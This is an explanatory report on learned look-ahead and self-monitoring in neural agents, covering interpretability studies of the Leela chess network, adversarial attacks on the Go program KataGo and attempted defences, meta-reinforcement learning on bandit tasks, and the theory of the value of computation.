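In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied an older Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it holds at a given square. The network learned from games that an earlier Leela model had played with search, so its training target was much like AlphaZero's.

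Jenner and colleagues needed positions that are hard to solve by pattern alone. They gave Leela and a much smaller network 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was nearly forced. About 22,500 puzzles passed. In one, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, because they count each player's turn as a move.

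They mainly used activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a "corrupted" copy by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They chose a change that made the winning move bad by Leela's evaluation but hardly affected the small network's output, so that shallow pattern matching would miss the difference. They ran Leela on the corrupted board and recorded its activations. Then they ran it on the original board, replaced the activations of one square at one layer with the recorded ones, and let the run continue. If the correct move's probability dropped sharply, that square had held information the network was using.

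They measured the drop in log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's destination (h4 in the example) at layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the corrupted square, averaged 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%. So Leela's choice of first move depends heavily on what it stores at a square that matters only two moves later.

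Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information travels. Leela is a transformer, and it moves information between squares through components called attention heads. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Setting the weight for that pair to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines. The network seems to use these heads to work out what the piece would do once it reached that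 square.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's destination from the activations, given the destination of the first. The probe was right on 92% of puzzles it had not seen, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. Together with the patching results, this is good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it.

The evidence comes from an unusual set of positions. Jenner and colleagues kept only hard puzzles that Leela solves. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker when the reply lands on a different square, and Leela may rely on simpler patterns in ordinary positions. The study also followed only one line of play per puzzle, whereas a search compares several.

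### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. The fifth move's destination affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than one on a random network. "Up to seven moves ahead" is therefore accurate, but describes the limit of the ability rather than its usual range.

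The head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth, and slightly from the seventh. It responds to similar arrangements of squares whether they arise early or late in the line, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at different depths. But other results suggest several specialised mechanisms. This head matters most when checkmate is near, while a neighbouring head matters more in other positions. In some types of three-move puzzle, no single head has a strong effect.

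Cruz also looked for evidence that Leela compares lines of play. He searched about four million puzzles for cases where Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and both had predictable continuations, and found about 600. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, as we would expect if the network compares the two continuations. The effects were small, however, and some of the groups he analysed had only a few dozen puzzles. Cruz concedes that he can't tell whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

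### Strong chess without self-play

This ability may not require self-play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million Lichess games, about 15 billion evaluations in all. They trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict those evaluations, without any self-play. The largest models reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans without searching during play.

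A search produced the training targets for both Leela and the Stockfish-trained network of Ruoss and colleagues. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the method of Ruoss and colleagues as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer, and Leela's policy likewise learns to match the visit shares of a tree search. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the Stockfish-trained network may also look ahead internally, since it resembles Leela in design and strength, but they did not test this. If it does, self-play would matter mainly as one way of generating search results to imitate. Leela's look-ahead would still be emergent, because training rewarded the network for matching the search's conclusions without specifying how to reach them, although those conclusions came from a system that itself looks ahead.

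### When Leela finds the right move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether Leela acts on what its look-ahead finds. They used the logit lens, which switches off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and sends what remains to the network's normal output stage, giving provisional move probabilities for each layer. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured greedy captures, layer 9 favoured checks and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. The winning knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output.

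In many other puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer and then fell from first place. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. To exclude lucky guesses, they required the full network to find each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played.

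In forgotten puzzles, Leela seems to look ahead as usual before overriding the result. Patching the third move's destination still has an unusually large effect, and probes can read that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The same attention head as before then moves the information back to the first move's destination. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the network's last attention stage, but the one remaining processing stage ranks a different move first. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% of them Leela replaces a forcing move with a quiet one.

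Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. They used Stockfish's measures of concepts such as king safety and threats to see which kinds of move each layer favours. The late layers shift from attacking moves towards defensive ones. They also changed the activations to weaken this preference. When they reduced the weight on the opponent's threats just before the last layer, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

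That is good causal evidence that the preference contributes, but the intervention also affects puzzles without forgotten answers. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones and solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Part of the gain may come from pushing the network towards attacking moves in puzzles where such moves are usually right. With the intervention, Leela newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

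When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training target does not explain the mistake. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied a preference that works in ordinary games. Its own value output could have revealed the error, since it rated the position after the correct move above the position after Leela's chosen move in 97.0% of cases. But that comparison requires playing each move and running the network again on the resulting position, which a single forward pass doesn't do.

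A chess player who works out a winning sacrifice but plays a safe move out of habit has a problem of control. Leela's failure is similar, although the network may have no controller and may simply add up two influences, with the stronger one winning. Removing the last layer would be a poor remedy because it would make the network much weaker overall. In a tournament between layers, the full network was rated 2268, and the version without its last layer 1670. Better control would mean relying on look-ahead in forced lines and on habit elsewhere. The written search supplies some of this control, since the complete program recovers the forgotten solutions if it can run enough simulations.

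### Planning is about the board

That the rook will go to h4, or that one line is better than another, is a fact about the game, even if the network compares the lines internally. Monitoring would require the network to represent something about its own computation, such as how reliable its look-ahead is in this position, or that look-ahead and habit lead to different moves. None of the Leela experiments described so far measures this, and neither do the experiments that found plans in networks trained on the box-pushing game Sokoban.

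A researcher could use the forgotten puzzles to probe the activations before the last layer for a sign that Leela is about to discard the right move. The network could do little with such a signal except shift weight from one candidate move to another, because every forward pass has the same 15 layers and can't be extended when something looks wrong.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

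A program that monitors its own judgement should also behave differently in positions it can't judge. Go provides a severe test of this. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the open-source Go program. They used AlphaZero's method, except that the opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

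The attacker first learned to get KataGo to pass early, which ended the game. After Wang and colleagues blocked this with a written rule and trained again, the new attacker found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, but does not do so in time.

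The attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of another 1,000 when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. With 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

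KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a lost game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. Search improved KataGo's judgement of the decisive positions, but not reliably enough, presumably because the network that misjudged the ring also evaluated the positions in the search tree.

A low win estimate would not necessarily have been a sign of monitoring either, because an estimate of 50% can mean that the position is balanced or that the program can't determine who is ahead. Wang and colleagues found a few channels deep in the network whose activations changed sharply when the researchers broke the ring by altering one stone. Those channels might carry the misjudgement itself rather than a warning about it, and no signal in KataGo's network kept it from losing.

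### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional network's focus on local patterns caused the weakness.

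| Defence | Attacker | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | newly adapted | 4,096 | 75% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | newly adapted | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | trained separately | 512 | 81% |
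| Vision transformer | newly adapted | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help, and the separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games once the defender ran 4,096 simulations. But each defended program learned to resist particular attacks without learning the general lesson about rings. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, and people find all of them about equally easy to counter. A different kind of attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 simulations by getting it to give away two stones for no benefit.

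Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strengths and habits may never have to learn to judge a ring. They have not shown this directly, and acknowledge that the weakness could come from deep learning in general. The self-play explanation would fit the pattern in Leela, where training produced a preference that suits the usual games but fails outside them.

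### Do human experts do any better?

One hidden weakness doesn't rule out metacognition, since human experts also have blind spots and are often confident in them. We don't know what weaknesses an opponent would find by practising millions of games against a frozen copy of a grandmaster, because nobody has been tested that way.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that meets part of this objection. A program fails the standard if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at moments chosen by an all-knowing observer, would consistently and intentionally do much better without hindsight. KataGo clearly fails, because amateurs can defend against these attacks virtually every time. But the standard measures competence, and a program could fail it while recognizing that it could not handle the position. The evidence against KataGo's self-knowledge is the win estimate of over 99%, which applies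 only to unfamiliar positions. KataGo predicts the result much better in ordinary self-play games.

The more telling difference may be how each responds to the loss. A person who had been certain of winning and then lost half the board would probably be wary of rings in the next game. KataGo's estimate also collapses, which is a clear sign of error, but its weights don't change during play, so the loss doesn't affect its estimates in the next game. The regret-guided version of AlphaZero described earlier would store such a position and train on it, but only if one came up in its own games.

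## How meta-reinforcement learning produces a learning procedure inside the activations

Unlike KataGo, a network with a memory could learn from a lost game without changing its weights, if training had prepared it to use what happened before. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains networks to do this. An agent practises on many related tasks until it acquires a procedure for learning new ones. If that procedure tracks what the agent doesn't yet know and directs its exploration accordingly, reward has produced something close to metacognition.

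### Learning with frozen weights

The recurrent form of meta-RL comes from two 2016 papers, *Learning to reinforcement learn* by Jane Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind, and *RL²* by Duan, Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI. (A different Wang led the KataGo experiments.) Both papers used a recurrent network, which has a memory because it passes its activations from each time step to the next.

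The training program draws a task at random from a distribution, such as slot machines with different odds, and the network works on it for a fixed number of steps. At each step the network receives its current observation, its last action and the reward that followed. When the task ends, the program resets the network's memory and draws another task. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward.

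Learning happens at two speeds. The weights change slowly over thousands of tasks in the outer loop, while the agent adapts to the current task in the inner loop. Researchers freeze the weights before testing, so if the agent still improves within a new task, the improvement must come from its activations. When Wang and colleagues (2016) removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance on their slot-machine tasks fell to chance.

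The outer loop looks for weights θ that maximise

*J*(θ) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …],

where E is an average over tasks drawn from the distribution and over what happens in each, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards within one task, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The network chooses each action from its history within the task. Duan and colleagues let it keep its memory over several attempts at the same task and counted the reward from all of them, so an agent in a new maze could profit from spending its first attempt looking around. Nothing in *J* refers to exploration or uncertainty. As the review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the need to balance exploring against exploiting is only implicit in the goal of earning the most reward over the whole period.

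### A bandit with one unknown

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several levers, called arms, each with its own chance of giving a reward. In one of the simplest versions that Wang and colleagues used, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the only other arm does so with probability 0.1. A coin toss at the start of each task decides which arm is which.

Before the first pull, the probability that the left arm is the good one is 0.5. If the agent pulls it and wins, Bayes' rule gives

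0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If it then pulls the left arm again and loses, the probability falls back to

0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

A loss on the right arm favours the left arm as much as a win on the left does. The whole history therefore reduces to one number, the count of results that favour the left arm minus the count that favour the right.

| Pull | Result | Net evidence for left | Probability that left is good | Expected reward from left |
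|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| left | win | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| left | loss | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| right | loss | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| left | win | 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| left | loss | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A network with frozen weights has to carry this number in its activations. Suppose it has just pulled the left arm for the second time and lost. Its current input is the same whether the first pull won or lost, but the probability that the left arm is good is 0.5 if the first pull won and about 0.01 if it lost. The network can tell these cases apart only by using its memory.

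An agent could also adapt to each new task with a cruder rule, staying with an arm after a win and switching after a loss, while remembering only the last result. In the long run, this agent would spend 90% of its time on the good arm and earn 0.82 per pull, while one that kept the full count would approach 0.9. The two agents differ in the last row of the table, where the cruder rule switches to the right arm after the loss, although the left is still nine times as likely to be the good one. So an agent can respond sensibly to evidence without tracking how much evidence it has.

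### Why the best policy takes account of its own ignorance

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how training can lead a network to the same answers as Bayes' rule without anyone programming the rule into it. For example, if the network pulls the left arm first in 1,000 training tasks and that arm is good in 500 of them, it will win about 450 times in those 500 tasks and about 50 times in the other 500. The left arm is therefore good in about 450 of the 500 tasks that begin with a win, or 90%. If the network pulls it again in those tasks, it will lose in about 45 of the 450 where the arm is good and about 45 of the 50 where it is bad, so after a win and a loss the two possibilities are equally likely. Because the sampled tasks already contain these outcomes in the proportions Bayes' rule gives, the network only has to fit them.

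Ortega and colleagues prove this for prediction. Suppose that after a win on the left the network states a probability *q* that the left arm is good, and that training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Its average penalty is

−0.9 log *q* − 0.1 log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* is 0.9. When the aim is reward instead of prediction, the same filtering applies to the value of actions. After a win on the left, pulling left again earns an average of 0.82 and pulling right earns 0.18, so training favours the left.

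An action can also be worth taking for what it reveals. Let *b* stand for the agent's belief, meaning the probabilities it should give to the possible tasks in the light of its history. Leaving out the discount, the most reward it can expect from its remaining *k* steps is

*V*ₖ(*b*) = max over actions of E[*r* + *V*ₖ₋₁(*b*′)],

where *b*′ is the belief after it has seen the result *r*. A policy that achieves this maximum is called Bayes-adaptive. It treats the belief as part of the agent's situation, and through *b*′ it gives credit to an action that will make later choices better. Since the agent can't see which task it is in, no other policy that relies on the same observations can earn more on average, and this is why the optimum of *J* is a Bayes-adaptive policy.

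The two-armed example doesn't test this, because both arms are equally informative and the agent gives up nothing by always pulling the one more likely to give a reward. Wang and colleagues therefore built a bandit with eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the arm that gives 5. An agent that tries the first ten arms in turn until it finds the best one earns 11 on average. An agent that pulls the eleventh arm first earns less on that pull (0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the others), but then earns 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. The trained network learned this second strategy.

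The informative arm, arm eleven, was the same in every task, and the agent was equally ignorant at the start of each one. A fixed routine of pulling arm eleven first and then the arm it indicates would earn just as much reward without any monitoring. The result therefore does not show that the agent noticed its ignorance and looked for information.

Bandits with independent arms are more demanding. An arm with one win and one loss has the same average as an arm with 50 of each, but its true win rate is much more likely to be well above that average, so it is the better one to try when many pulls are left. To act on this difference, an agent needs to represent how much it has learned about each arm as well as the reward it expects.

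Wang and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 such tasks of 100 pulls each, drawing each arm's reward probability at random between 0 and 1. On new tasks, the best networks lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms but more than Gittins indices, which give the Bayes-optimal choice. In further tests, the network explored for longer before settling on an arm when the reward probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, which take more pulls to tell apart, than when they were 0.75 and 0.25.

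### A model of the prefrontal cortex

Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that brains learn in a similar way. On the standard account, the neurotransmitter dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and this signal gradually strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. The researchers proposed that this slow process also trains the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, to carry out faster learning in its own activity. In their simulations, a small recurrent network reproduced findings from people, monkeys and rats. This match doesn't establish that brains work this way, just as fitting Murph's responses equally well didn't establish which model was right.

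One simulation used the two-step task, which psychologists designed to separate model-free learning from planning with a model of the task. The agent chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state 1 in 80% of cases and to state 2 otherwise, while B does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities occasionally swap. If the agent chooses A, lands in the less likely state 2, and gets a reward, a simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, while a learner that uses the task's structure switches to B because B is more likely to lead to state 2. The trained network behaved like the second learner, even though the outer loop that trained it was model-free.

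A model-free system can produce this planning-like pattern if it represents the situation suitably. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and suspected that this simpler explanation applied to their network. Because the task has only two hidden conditions, a network that tracks which state currently yields more reward could have learned one fixed response to each condition, without imagining any consequences. The 2018 paper argues that the influence of choices several trials back rules out one model-free explanation of similar behaviour in rats, and it finds much the same influence in the network. But we would also expect that influence in a network that gathers evidence over many trials about which state yields more reward.

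Another simulation comes closer to metacognition because it concerns how fast the agent learns. The animal in the tone example moved its averages towards each new payoff by a fixed fraction α, its learning rate. If an arm's average is 0.8 and the next pull pays nothing, an α of 0.1 lowers the average to 0.72 and an α of 0.5 lowers it to 0.4. A small α is better when the odds are stable, because a single loss is probably bad luck, while a large α is better when the odds change often, because old results soon become useless. In an experiment by Behrens and colleagues, people likewise learned faster when the odds kept reversing.

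Wang and colleagues (2018) gave their network the same kind of task. In one half of each test the odds held steady for 100 trials, and in the other half they reversed every 25 trials. Although the network got no signal indicating which half it was in, its behaviour corresponded to a higher learning rate when the odds were changing. In both halves, that rate was orders of magnitude above the outer loop's learning rate of 0.00005. About 37% of the network's 48 recurrent units tracked whether the odds were volatile.

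The learning rate in this result describes the network's behaviour. The researchers estimated it by fitting the updating rule above to short runs of choices, and the network may not contain any quantity that corresponds to α. In the similar 2016 experiment, the fit improved when they allowed for some unexplained choices, which they took as a sign that the network was following a somewhat different rule. The volatility signal is also only a correlation. To test whether those units set the speed of learning, a researcher would have to change their activity in a stable period and see whether the network began to overreact to single losses.

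### Comparing trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents

If training works as the theory predicts, a trained network should behave like a Bayes-optimal agent and perhaps also perform similar internal computations. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested for both similarities on 14 small tasks for which they could calculate the optimal solution. Ten tasks required predicting an outcome, such as the next toss of a biased coin, and four were two-armed bandits. Each task lasted 20 steps.

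The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal agents. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the same solution.

Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal workings of the trained network and the optimal agent by treating each as a machine that moves from one internal state to another as results come in. For a biased coin, the optimal agent's state is just the number of heads and tails so far. They gave both agents the same inputs, trained a small translator network to convert one agent's states into the other's, and checked whether the converted states led to the right outputs. Converting the trained network's states into the optimal agent's worked well, but the reverse was sometimes inaccurate. This is probably because heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the optimal agent in the same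 state, two heads and one tail, but can leave the trained network in two different states. The trained network retains the order of the tosses, even though the order doesn't matter, because training doesn't push it to discard that information.

On the bandit tasks, the states of *untrained* networks often matched those of the optimal agent about as closely as the states of trained networks did. Random connections tend to give every history its own pattern of activity, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from the pattern much as it could from a recording of the game. A successful translation can therefore reveal little about what training did, which is an example of the problem with powerful probes described earlier. The important contribution of training is to make the network's choices depend on the counts. Good choices are evidence of that dependence, and adding one imaginary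 win to the network's memory would test it more directly.

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for matching the optimum: some setting of the weights must be able to represent the optimal solution, and training must find it. Duan and colleagues had earlier found a case where the second condition failed. With five arms and ten pulls, their network earned 6.7 on average, compared with 6.6 for Gittins indices. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for Gittins indices. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, it performed as well as that method, which showed that the network could represent the better procedure but reinforcement learning had not found it.

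### Alchemy, where the agents missed the structure

Bandits are simple enough that almost any sensible use of the history does fairly well. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built *Alchemy*, a video game in which an agent has much more to discover. In each trial, the agent has a minute to dip three stones in any of twelve potions, which change a stone's appearance and value, before dropping the stones into a cauldron for points. The potions' effects stay the same for ten trials, and then the game draws a new set of effects, or "chemistry", from 167,424 possibilities.

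All chemistries share regularities. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects, so an agent that has seen what red does doesn't need to test green. Agents could learn such regularities in the outer loop and use them in the inner loop to work out each new chemistry from a few experiments.

The researchers trained two strong agents, IMPALA and V-MPO, and compared them with three hand-built ones. The ideal observer keeps a probability distribution over all the chemistries, updates it by Bayes' rule and searches for the best actions within each trial. The oracle also searches, but it has access to the chemistry from the start. The random agent dips a stone in random potions until the stone reaches its maximum value, then starts on another.

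| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| IMPALA | 140.2 |
| Random potions | 145.7 |
| V-MPO | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Oracle | 288.5 |

V-MPO's score was less than 8% of the way from the random agent's to the ideal observer's. It scored 155.4 on a version that replaced the 3D world with a list of symbols, so vision and movement were not the main problem. The ideal observer came within about four points of the oracle, so an agent that knows the regularities loses very few points by having to find out the chemistry. The trained agents had apparently failed to learn those regularities, and Wang, King and colleagues conclude that V-MPO relied on a superficial strategy that ignored the structure of the game.

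One remedy is to build in a procedure that training did not produce. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports significant improvements on the symbolic version from an agent designed, like AlphaZero, to plan ahead with a model.

Another remedy is to train on more varied tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA (2023), is the best-known attempt to do so at scale. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that AdA's developers repurposed a commercial game engine to generate complex tasks and curricula. They call such projects rare exceptions in a field that still works mostly on toy problems, because varied tasks are expensive to produce.

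Their own experiments illustrate the dependence on variety. They study in-context reinforcement learning, a newer name for adaptation that uses the history in an agent's context without changing its weights. In one test, an agent had six attempts to find the most rewarding of 81 cells in a grid. The researchers could change the environment by shuffling the cells, or change the reward scheme by assigning new rewards. Meta-RL agents did better on unfamiliar tasks after training on more environments or reward schemes, but they did nearly as well as on familiar tasks only after training on many of both.

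Grigsby and colleagues then propose a hybrid agent that copes better with new kinds of reward. During training, it earns a bonus for visiting places where its predictions have been poor, and researchers can adjust how much this bonus counts. Monitoring prediction errors to decide where to explore is a good metacognitive strategy, but the designers specified it in this agent.

### Is this only conditioning on observations?

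Botvinick and his co-authors present the inner learning procedure as an emergent effect of training. Some critics have replied that the effect is unsurprising, because an agent that can't see which task it faces has to rely on what it has observed, so any policy that earns a lot of reward will change its behaviour as the observations come in. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?*, a 2019 paper that uses the same method, allows for this reading. It notes that the whole procedure can also be viewed as ordinary model-free learning on a partially observed problem, in which the hidden part is the identity of the current task. On this view, the agent is responding to its observations, as a robot does when it turns left after seeing a wall on its right, and the response looks like learning because the observations include rewards.

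The critics are right that adaptive behaviour is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on a task that the psychologist Harry Harlow gave to monkeys. Each block of trials introduced two new objects, one of which always hid food, and after long practice the monkeys chose correctly from the second trial onwards. The best networks did the same with pictures they had never seen. But a network can do this by repeating its first choice if it was rewarded and switching if it wasn't, so the result doesn't show that the network contains a search over possible strategies.

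But the objection doesn't rule out learning, because Bayesian learning consists of conditioning on observations. At least some of the critics accept both descriptions. For metacognition, the important question is what the agent conditions on. An agent that stays after a win and switches after a loss uses only the latest result, while one that explores a poorly known arm uses a measure of how much it has found out, though both are conditioning on observations.

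The critics also argue that it is unsurprising for reinforcement learning to find a nearly optimal policy that adapts, because the optimal policy itself adapts. But in the game Alchemy, the optimal policy adapts very well, and two powerful agents still fell far short of it. So the fact that tracking its uncertainty would increase a network's reward doesn't show that the network does so.

### How much of this is monitoring and control

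The belief that the left arm is probably the good one is about the arm, just as Leela's expectation that a rook will reach h4 is about the board. But the amount of evidence behind the belief, such as one win and one loss or 50 of each, reflects how far the agent's own learning has progressed. A network that carries this information and uses it to decide whether to keep exploring is monitoring its learning, at least on the wide definition from the start of the report. Volatility is also a property of the world, but a network that changes how strongly a new result alters its beliefs is controlling its own learning.

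The learned procedure is a more persuasive case of emergence than anything in AlphaZero. No designer wrote a rule for exploring under uncertainty or for raising the learning rate. No separate component holds such a rule either, because the same recurrent units carry the evidence and produce the choice. Observers can decode some of the relevant quantities, although the agent can't report any of them in words.

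The monitoring is limited, however, because an onlooker who saw the same pulls and payoffs could work out the agent's uncertainty equally well. In Basile and Hampton's terms, the signal is public, whereas the strength of a monkey's memory is private. To test for a private signal, a researcher could scramble part of the network's memory halfway through a task. A network that only carries a count will keep acting on the false count as confidently as before, while one that monitors its memory should start exploring again.

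The uncertainty also covers only the possibilities that came up in training. Ortega and colleagues assume that the true task belongs to the class the agent trained on. Suppose an agent has trained only on pairs of arms in which one is good and the other bad, and is then given two arms that each give a reward with probability 0.1. It will treat every loss on one arm as evidence that the other is good. If it is optimal for its training tasks, it will keep switching between the arms and never conclude that both are poor. Wang and colleagues found in 2016 that training on arms with linked reward probabilities harmed performance on independent arms. However, networks trained on pairs with reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 also did well on linked pairs with any reward probabilities.

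*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) makes the related point that agents that reach the optimum are neutral towards ambiguity, so they act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. Such an agent is indifferent between a single bet on a fair coin and one on a coin of unknown bias, because the chance of winning is 0.5 in both cases. People tend to prefer the fair coin. The researchers trained agents that treat a lack of knowledge differently from ordinary chance, but they had to change the training procedure to do it. Standard meta-RL gives an agent a reason to reduce its ignorance when it can benefit from the information later, but no reason to be cautious about ignorance itself.

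The designers of these agents still made many of the important decisions. They supplied the last action and reward as inputs, chose a type of network that retains information by default, reset its memory between tasks, and decided how many steps each task would last, which determines how much exploration is worthwhile. They also gave the network a bonus during training for varying its actions, which they gradually withdrew in the bandit experiments. Most importantly, they chose the training tasks. In the volatility experiment, these switched between stable and changing odds, so a flexible learning rate earned more reward. If the level of volatility had stayed the same throughout training, the network would have gained nothing from adjusting its learning rate.

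The recurrent networks in these experiments also do a fixed amount of computation for each choice, whether the evidence is evenly balanced or overwhelming. An uncertain network can gather more evidence by pulling another arm, but it can't delay the pull to compute for longer.

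## Agents that learn when to think

An agent that could think longer before acting would need some way to tell when the extra thinking is worth the time. Several research groups have given agents this option and let training determine when they use it.

### What a thought is worth

The usual measure comes from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who set it out in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). The value of a computation is the improvement it can be expected to make to a decision, minus its cost. Let *Q*(*a*) be the agent's present estimate of the value of action *a*, and *Q*′(*a*) the estimate it would have after thinking. For a single computation,

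value of computation = E[max *Q*′(*a*)] − max *Q*(*a*) − cost,

where E is an average over the results that the thinking might produce. The first term is the value of whichever action looks best afterwards, and the second is the value of the action that looks best now. If the same action would come out on top whatever the result, the first two terms are equal and the agent loses the cost of thinking for nothing, however much it learns.

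Suppose an agent in a maze takes 400 ms to move one square and 120 ms to imagine a route. The path it is about to take may include a detour of four extra moves, which would add 1,600 ms. If there is a 10% chance that imagining a route will let it avoid the detour, thinking saves 160 ms of movement on average, for a net saving of 40 ms. If the chance is 5%, thinking saves only 80 ms of movement on average, so the agent does better to set off at once. The two options break even at 7.5%.

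This formula treats the next computation as the last, which can make an agent stop too early. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) analyse an example. An agent must choose between a lever that gives a reward of 1 half the time and a second lever that gives the same reward either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal chances. Before choosing, it can simulate pulls of the second lever, but each simulation subtracts a small amount from its reward. After one simulated failure, the second lever's expected reward is 4/9. A simulated success would only bring the two levers level, so one more simulation can't improve the decision. But two successes in a row would raise the second lever to 5/9. This happens with probability 2/9, so the pair of simulations would add about 0.012 to the expected reward, before subtractions. If each simulation subtracts 0.005, and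 the agent runs the second only when the first succeeds, it loses about 0.007 on average and should go on thinking. Hay and colleagues also prove that the one-step rule never makes an agent continue thinking when the optimal policy would stop.

### Why an exact calculation defeats its purpose

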